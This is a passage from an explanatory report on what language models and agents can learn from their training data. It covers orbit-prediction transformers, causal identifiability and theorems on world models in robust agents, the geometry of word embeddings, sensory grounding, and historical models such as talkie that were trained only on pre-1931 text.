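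The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it has to learn which are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published orbit model and found that it had only partly learned this. The best weighted sum of the numbers representing a bin accounted for 86% of the variation in its true position. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute distances, let alone forces. In smaller experiments, networks represented positions more accurately with more data and less accurately with more bins. According to their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

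Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem, but small errors then build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training to teach the network to correct for errors. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using coordinates predicted better than those using bins, whatever the amount of data. Without noise, the coordinate networks could do worse when data was plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

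These two changes produced a good model of ellipses, but not of forces. The third change was to limit the context, the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before it to predict the next. The researchers used probes to find out how much of the variation in each quantity they could recover from the network's representations:

| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
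|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | 99.8% |

The change between these extremes was gradual. The network with the long context also predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that fits ellipses.

The result is narrower than Newton's law because all the planets in this experiment orbit a sun of the same mass. Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass, which nobody can work out from two positions alone. The probes also don't show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned forces would predict better in situations unlike its training data.

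The same kind of orbit data produced both outcomes, so the learner's design determined which one occurred. The data allowed both because the simulated planets in both studies did not pull on each other. Their orbits were exact ellipses, so a network that fits ellipses makes no mistake that more of this data could correct. Simulations with strong pulls between planets would contain orbits that no fixed ellipse fits, and training on them might lead a network to learn forces even with a long context. The data more clearly limited what a network could learn about the planets' masses, since the main set of orbits contained almost no information about them.

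### When more observations cannot help

Kepler's and Newton's accounts make different predictions once planets disturb each other. Other accounts make identical predictions about everything an observer could record, and differ only in what they predict will happen when somebody intervenes.

Suppose that X and Y can each be 0 or 1, and that a very long set of records contains these combinations:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
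|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 0 | 5% | 45% |

Two binary variables, X and Y, might agree 90% of the time because X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it with a probability of 90%, or because Y is the coin flip and X does the copying. Both accounts give the same joint probabilities, since each matching pair has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in either direction. A model trained to predict the records can therefore reach the same minimum loss, about 1.02 nats per pair, whichever account is true, and adding more records would not change this.

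A third possibility is that X and Y each copy an unrecorded variable, Z, correctly about 94.7% of the time. They then agree when both copy correctly or both fail, which again happens 90% of the time.

Now someone sets X by hand, ignoring whatever normally determines it:

| Account | Agreement in the records | Agreement when someone sets X |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 90% |
| Y causes X | 90% | 50% |
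| Z causes both | 90% | 50% |

If Y is hot weather and X is the reading on an unreliable thermometer, warming the thermometer changes X but not Y. A model that has perfectly learned the table of probabilities for X and Y can give the probability of hot weather for a given reading, but it can't determine from the table what would happen if someone changed the reading.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy of three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls these levels seeing, doing and imagining. The table answers questions about seeing. Questions about doing concern what happens when someone sets X, and questions about imagining concern what would have happened if they had set it differently. A theorem about the hierarchy implies that observations alone are almost never enough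 to answer every question about doing.

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains that inferring causes from observations requires further assumptions. Knowing which event came first rules out one direction of causation, but it may not be enough to establish the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it.

A language model only reads, but it can get beyond the first level because text includes reports of what happened when people intervened, such as clinical trials, repair guides and discussions of software bugs. If a document truthfully reports that someone warmed the thermometer and the weather stayed the same, a reader can rule out the first account without repeating the experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems trained without acting can learn strategies for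 discovering causes and use them later, when they can act. Explanations in the training data helped. According to the paper, systems that learn by acting are still likely to develop more robust strategies.

### What robustness requires

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) argues that coping with a changed environment requires a causal model, and that associations are not enough. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

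The agent in the theorem observes part of its environment and makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, which earns a score. Before it decides, someone changes the environment, for example by setting a variable by hand, and tells the agent what the change is. The theorem covers a large set of such changes, including random mixtures of them. If the agent always decides as well as possible, an outsider can use its decisions alone to work out the whole network of causes that affect the score, with their probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of this, the outsider gets an approximation whose error is proportional to the shortfall.

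To apply the method to X and Y, suppose the agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly without seeing X. With probability q, someone sets X to 1; otherwise, someone sets Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9q, so the agent should switch its guess from 0 to 1 when q rises above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If Y causes X, then Y is 1 with probability 0.5q, so guessing 1 is never better. Someone who watches only the guesses can therefore tell which variable causes the other, and can calculate the 90% from the value of q at which the agent switches.

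An agent trained only on the table of X and Y cannot learn which of these two strategies to follow. Richens and Everitt conclude from the theorem that if the training data does not determine the causal structure, an agent cannot learn that structure from the data or become robust in this sense.

The theorem assumes robustness to changes in every variable in the environment, which is a strong assumption for a real system. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. They also assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment.

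A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, also objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses and that nobody tells them exactly what has changed. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that adapting without being told is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must also have the causal knowledge.

The other objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. The outsider reconstructs a causal model in terms of variables they choose, and different variables would give a different model. The theorem does not show that the agent contains a separate component that it uses as a model. This objection seems right, but it does not affect the conclusion about data, because the agent must have got the information from somewhere.

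### What reaching many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that can achieve many goals in an unchanging environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

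Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another. From the agent's choices, an outsider can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about their environment.

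To find P, the outsider offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the agent will try the action 100 times. It can press one button to bet that the action will lead to the chosen state at most k times, or another to bet that this will happen more than k times. The outsider varies k to find where the agent switches buttons. If P is 0.3, a good agent switches when k is around 30.

An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to know the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover them from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. Agents can also fail to learn about rare transitions. However, the theorem's requirement that agents be competent at every goal may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed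 completely at some goals.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals than to be robust to changes. When X and Y are both part of the current state, the agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action affects their next values. It does not need to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X unless someone changes one of them directly.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model for planning. The theorem's meaning also depends on what counts as a "world model", which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes as a loosely defined term. Richens and colleagues use it to mean accurate probabilities for what happens next. The orbit transformer does very well by that standard, although it failed the test of whether it had learned Newton's mechanics.

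*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. Oddly, the result implies that even an agent whose observations are the same in every state must "contain" a model of the world. The goals refer to the true states, so choosing the better bet requires knowing the probabilities, though the agent can then succeed by moving at random. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it no longer needs a model of the underlying world. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proved a version about predicting observations, for environments that can be restarted.

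Most trained systems have narrower goals than these theorems assume. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and consider an agent that maximises a single reward. If an observer knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the agent's best policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore perform one task perfectly while its behaviour reveals very little about its environment.

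## How word statistics form concepts, and what words leave out

A model that predicts the next token well has to learn which words tend to appear together, and these patterns partly reflect how the world is arranged. "April" appears near "May" more often than near "October", partly because holidays, harvests and school terms often run from one month into the next. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed how these patterns can lead a model to arrange its representations of the months in a circle.

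### From counts to coordinates

Let Pᵢ be the share of words in a text collection that are word i, and Pᵢⱼ the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If words occurred independently of each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the difference:

PMI(i, j) = ln[Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)].

Suppose "ski" and "snow" each make up one word in 10,000. By chance, they would make up one nearby pair in 100 million. If they make up three in 100 million instead, their PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. Words that occur together as often as expected by chance have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often have a negative PMI.

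A word embedding gives each word one list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. The best-known method, word2vec, dates from 2013 and gives similar lists to words that appear near similar words. Two lists can be compared by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the lists are long enough, word2vec best meets its training objective when this sum matches the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words.

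Word2vec thus approximately factors a table, or matrix, of PMI values. A table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce them all. The best approximation keeps the strongest patterns in the table, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns each word a number, and multiplying the matrix by the eigenvector only rescales the eigenvector. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Each eigenvector the embedding keeps gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

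### The circle of months

Suppose that the PMI of two months depends only on how many months apart they are, counting the shorter way around the year. Call this value C(d) for months that are d apart. Now number the months from 1 to 12 and give month m the value cos(30m°), which makes one complete wave per year. When the matrix multiplies this wave, the months d steps before and after month m together contribute

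C(d) [cos(30(m − d)°) + cos(30(m + d)°)] = 2 C(d) cos(30d°) cos(30m°).

Every contribution is a multiple of cos(30m°), so their sum is too, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The same is true of sin(30m°), which has the same eigenvalue, and of waves that repeat several times a year.

The function C determines which waves are strongest. For example, if C is 1 for a month paired with itself and halves with every step away, the eigenvalues are:

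| Waves per year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.33 |

There is also a constant pattern, with an eigenvalue of 2.95, but it has the same value for every month, so it does not separate them. The strongest patterns that do separate them are the cosine and sine waves with one cycle per year. Used as two coordinates, they place month m on a circle at an angle of 30m degrees. January is at 30 degrees, April at 120, and July at 210, directly opposite January. The waves with two cycles per year add a smaller up-and-down bend, which gives the circle the shape of a Pringles crisp in three dimensions.

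Karkada and colleagues checked the theory on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a measure similar to PMI that stays between −2 and 2. The score for two months fell roughly exponentially as the gap between them grew, and the months formed the predicted circle in the embeddings. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the plot's axes. The months also formed a circle in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. "May" was out of place in that model too when it appeared alone, but the distortion faded when the prompt began with "The month of the year is".

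The same theory covers historical years and places. Years do not repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve instead of a circle. The Wikipedia embeddings followed this curve except for kinks around the two world wars, which many articles discuss. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depended only on distance gave patterns broadly similar to those in the embeddings and in two Google models. But the strongest pattern for the states in Gemma distinguished names made up of two tokens, such as West Virginia, and was unrelated to geography.

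### Removing the evidence

To test whether the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then computed embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word, and the months still formed a circle in the right order.

This happens because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". When the researchers used a table containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the scores between months set to zero, they still recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

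Mathematically, the effect gets stronger as the vocabulary grows because the eigenvalue of the yearly wave is proportional to the number of seasonal words, while the pairs of months always fill just 144 entries of the table. With enough seasonal words, erasing those entries hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

This experiment changed the table, not the text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also remove some evidence about the other words in those sentences. However, Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study that deleted the sentences containing pairs such as "king" and "queen". The embeddings could still complete analogies that involved both words.

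Filtering a few kinds of sentence out of the training data is unlikely to remove a concept that affects the use of many words, because the remaining sentences still reflect it. An arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthday, can't be inferred from how other words are used.

The proofs apply to word embeddings. The evidence that they also describe large language models is that the shapes match. The theory does not explain how models represent hierarchies, such as dogs being mammals and mammals being animals.

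### How often a relation must appear

Many concepts are relations between two things, such as a country and its capital. A language model sometimes represents a relation linearly, meaning that one rule (multiply by a fixed matrix, then add a fixed list of numbers) turns the representation of almost any country into one that produces its capital. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated how often the two terms must appear together in the training data for this to happen.

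The researchers studied 24 factual relations in three open models, estimating the rule for each relation from eight examples. They tested each rule by using it to edit the model's representation of a subject. For instance, if a model correctly said that Miles Davis played the trumpet, they tried to make it say that he played the guitar. They also counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the two OLMo models, they did this at eight points during training.

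The edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had appeared together often enough. The threshold was an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether the OLMo models reached the threshold early or late in training. Edit success had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, 0.66 with subject frequency, and 0.59 with object frequency.

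These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they do not show how many documents a model needs to learn one fact. Some relations became linear below the threshold. Merullo and colleagues did not add or remove documents, so frequent relations may have been easier to represent for reasons other than their frequency.

A model can answer correctly without a linear rule. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. The model may have stored these facts one at a time, or used a more complicated rule that the method cannot detect.

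Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression that used how well the linear rules worked for a term to estimate how often the term had appeared in OLMo's training text. They then applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from that model's training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. For regressions trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

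Single estimates can be far off. The true count for Princess Diana in GPT-J's training text was 27,094. The regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. The method could give outsiders a rough idea of what a secret text collection contains, provided the developer has released the model, because it requires access to the model's internal representations.

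### Sight, touch and movement

Co-occurrence can reveal only what affects people's choice of words. Writers seldom explain which muscles they use to lift a cup, an omission known as reporting bias. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this kind of knowledge models learn anyway.

The researchers used two existing collections of word ratings from more than 4,000 people in total. The first covers features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The second covers how strongly people experience it through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through movements of five body parts. The researchers gave four models almost the same instructions as the human raters, then compared the models' ratings with the human ones for about 4,400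 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

People also disagree about such ratings, so the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons (features × models) | Comparisons where the model did not agree significantly less |
|---|---|---|
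| Emotion, size, imageability and similar | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes for the senses and movement. On vision, touch and movements of the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other. The two text-only models had no successes on these features, although GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.90 with the human average.

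To test whether images explained the improvement, Xu and colleagues ranked all 18 features by how strongly people's ratings of them correlated with their ratings for vision. Imageability had a correlation of 0.69 with vision, while taste was unrelated to it (0.01). The more strongly a feature correlated with vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement among the features, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

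That pattern fits the idea that images help, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI has not published the details of its training. Xu and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3, an open text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They took this as support for their conclusion that models still have trouble with the senses and movement, but it also suggests that better training on text could account for some of GPT-4's advantage.

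Human sensory and motor ratings can supply some of the information missing from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which training models on some of these ratings substantially improved their performance. This suggests that the gap comes partly from what people write down, not only from the lack of a body. But a model might learn to predict the ratings without using the information for anything else.

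### Colour without sight

Colour is a useful test because its structure is known and people perceive it by sight alone. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how text-only models represent colour words with a standard colour space, in which distance matches how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements were significantly similar, more so for warm colours than for cool ones. The researchers did not expect a perfect match, because people use colour words for much more than describing what they see. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), a follow-up with a much larger set of colour descriptions, found a weaker match for abstract and subjective ones.

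People blind from birth also learn about colour from language. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age shared sighted people's intuition that red is heavier than yellow, although less strongly.

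Blind people's knowledge has gaps where conversation provides little information. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people also agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other objects.

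People may also know a fact about appearance without using it to organise their concepts. In another study described in *Haptic Compensation*, most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. A language model that gives the right colour for a banana may similarly make little use of colour when it judges which fruits are alike.

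The comparison between blind people and language models has limits. Blind people can touch, smell and peel a banana, and what they learn about its shape overlaps with what sighted people see. A text-only model has no such experience, but it learns from far more text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. If a text-only model matches blind people's knowledge of colour, that shows text contains the information, but not that people could learn it from language as a model does. Measuring neighbour overlap between separately trained image and text models also tests how much the two kinds of data have in common.

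### The same output from different internal organisation

A model that matches people's ratings or answers does not necessarily organise its concepts as people do. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

The original came from Picbreeder, a website where a small network drew each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and the website altered the networks behind them to produce new ones. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form. They then trained another network with the same structure, starting from random values, to reproduce the colour of each pixel. The new network's skull looked identical to the original.

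Since each neuron's output can also be plotted as a picture, the researchers could see how each network built its picture of the skull. The bred network had symmetrical patterns from its early layers on, with different neurons for features such as the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns and produced a symmetrical picture only in its final layer. Changing a single connection in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

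Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation unified and factored because it encodes a regularity like symmetry once and reuses it, and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled because it encodes the same regularity in several unconnected ways and mixes unrelated features together. The difference remained when they looked at combinations of neurons and when they changed many connections at once in random directions, which suggests that it doesn't arise only from examining individual neurons.

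The trained network learned from the exact output of the bred one, so the training data could not have determined how it was organised. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on the symmetry, whereas ordinary training fitted the network to the finished picture from the start. If they are right, a language model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time may develop a separate way of adding for each.

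Other differences between breeding and training could also be responsible, such as the fact that the bred networks started small and grew. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. One resulting network drew a skull and was much less fractured than the skull network that Kumar and colleagues had trained, but it had no separate controls for features like the eyes and mouth. Network design matters too. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), ordinary training can find well-organised solutions, but only in networks within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.

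A network's internal organisation can affect how much it forgets when it learns something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back. The rest of the picture deteriorated much less in the bred networks. To test whether organisation was the cause, they trained ordinary networks to draw a butterfly while encouraging their neurons to respond the same way to its left and right sides. This reduced the damage by 47%. Encouraging the wrong symmetry, between top and bottom, increased the damage.

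### Evidence from larger models

For large language models, some of the evidence comes from inconsistent answers. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but it failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. As Kumar and colleagues point out, GPT-4 could still have separate procedures that all happen to work, just as the trained network drew a perfect skull. Correct answers alone therefore cannot show whether a model uses one general procedure or several separate ones.

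Studies of models' internal computations provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a model trained on Othello moves. The model updated its representation of the board using many narrow rules about particular squares instead of the general rules of the game. Another study found that Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly with a rule for numbers "around" certain values.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tested small transformers on artificial sequences made by combining several simple processes. Representing every combination of the processes' states would have taken 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately took only 10. The transformers tended to represent the processes separately. Ordinary training can therefore lead a model to represent the parts of its data separately when those parts are independent.

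*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence on how well the most advanced language models organise their knowledge. Models represent days, months and colours in simple shapes, such as a circle for the months, which suggests that they have organised these subjects well. But the paper also cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Such a drop could have many causes, and nobody has shown how much of a large model's knowledge is fractured.

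Sheppard and colleagues also developed a training method that encourages a model to organise its representations better. A second network learns the regular patterns in the representations, and training penalises departures from them. They tested the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, in which counting starts again from 0 after 96, and x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Models often memorise the training examples for such problems long before they can solve new ones. With the method, the median number of training steps before the model could solve new problems fell from 98,000 to 8,000. The method has not yet been applied to large language models, and they expect that it will need changes to work with larger networks and more varied data.

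## Models trained only on text from before a given year

Word statistics change over time, so a model trained only on old text should form some concepts that differ from those of a model trained on the web. For example, TimeCapsuleLLM is a small language model trained on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875, the year before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. According to DonanımHaber's *Geçmişten gelen yapay zeka*, a Turkish news report, the model sometimes treats "telephone" as the name of a secret device for diplomats.

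Researchers call such systems historical or "vintage" models. They amount to an experiment in which the world is the same but the record stops early. Several teams have built larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1900 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
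| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and compared it with talkie and GPT-1900 in *A Language Model from 1913*. They did not test Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. Comparing models within that family should show the effect of a few more years of text more clearly than comparing talkie with TypewriterLM, because those two also differ in size and amount of training text.

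### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. One of their reasons was that nearly all modern models learn from the web, directly or indirectly, so it is hard to tell which traits these models share because of that source.

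The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

Modern wording may be another cause. Luo and colleagues examined this possibility with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue. They first removed questions that required knowledge from after 1800. Then they had Claude, a modern model, rewrite some of the remaining questions in an older setting and style. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

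| Model | Later topics removed | Also rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing the topics changed the scores very little, but rewriting the questions reduced Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 percentage points to less than 2. An ordinary test therefore partly measures how familiar a model is with modern prose.

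On questions from the period itself, talkie beats its twin. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions whose answers come mostly from texts published between 1831 and 1930. A model passes a question if it gives the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie passed 44% and its twin 34%. When filling gaps in period texts, they scored 40% and 18%, though style explains part of that difference. Further training on period text raised a modern 7-billion-parameter model from 9% to 36% on the gap-filling questions, so a model can learn the style without being ignorant of later history.

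When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 23% on knowledge and inference, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable in general. Astra was also better at imitating the style of a given year, with answers that sounded 4 years too modern on average, compared with almost 13 for talkie. But the best modern models still exaggerate what seems quaint about the past, adding needless "thees" and "thous" or making female characters too pious.

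Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their page still described it as in training.

### Surprise and recall after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues tested where talkie's knowledge ends by giving it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured surprise as the model's loss on each description, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

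Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. Average surprise for talkie's base model, the version without chat training, was 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 1.24 and 1.60. A modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise. In the historical models, surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff. That may be because people go on writing about an event for decades, so text that stops in 1930 contains only a small part of what they would eventually write about 1928.

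Some of the surprise may come from new words instead of new events. A model whose training text ends in 1930 will assign "transistor" a low probability regardless of what the sentence means. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured this effect in small models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, by putting older and newer words into matching sentences. For the largest model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the newer words than for the older ones. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

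Luo and colleagues also asked the historical models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question.

| Chat version | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM (the better of two) | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |

TypewriterLM's failure to recall an event from 1950 is weak evidence about what its training text contains, because it also fails to recall 94% of the events from before its cutoff. Such failures are much more informative for talkie, which recalls about a third of the earlier events and almost none of the later ones.

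### Concepts and beliefs from the period

Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931, was asked to describe the world in 2026. It described a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by iron railways, with steamships that take ten days from London to New York. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces the answer. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the forecast was out of date before talkie's cutoff. Talkie's training text spans at least a century, and nothing in its training makes it answer from the standpoint of 1930. According to Duvenaud, as reported in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, talkie can't work out its own cutoff date.

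In The Decoder's test, Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although it described conflict between China and Japan as possible. In another user's test, described by Futurism, it predicted that there would be a world war in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. Its answers are so inconsistent that a single one is poor evidence of what the model "believes".

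In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers to each of 12 moral questions from talkie and from GPT-5.5. The two models usually took opposite sides on ten of the questions. For instance, talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful". This overstates how much the models differ on moral questions in general, because the researchers chose contested ones, including some on which public opinion had changed greatly. They also had to restrict GPT-5.5's answers to make it take a side.

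Talkie's verdicts may differ from those of the public in 1930. Yakura and colleagues could compare its verdicts on eight of the questions with the earliest Gallup polls, from the 1930s to the 1960s, and the verdicts matched the majority view on five. This is a loose check because the polls came after the cutoff. The mismatch could also come from who wrote the training text. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* cites a warning from psychologists that historical texts tend to come from elites.

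Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define words whose meanings shifted during the Industrial Revolution. It defined a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses and a wheel as a disk turned by a locomotive. Asked about "matches", it wrote about competition and did not mention lighting fires. The model's 1913 cutoff can't explain the missing meaning, because shops sold friction matches from the 1820s. Luo and colleagues note that another prompt might bring out a different sense.

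Some strange answers don't reflect what people believed in any period. *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian news report from highload.tech, describes talkie naming the leader of the Nazi party as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870, which nobody in 1930 believed. Adolf Hitler was probably a minor figure in the English-language text of the 1920s, and models often get rare facts wrong.

### Later facts in old collections

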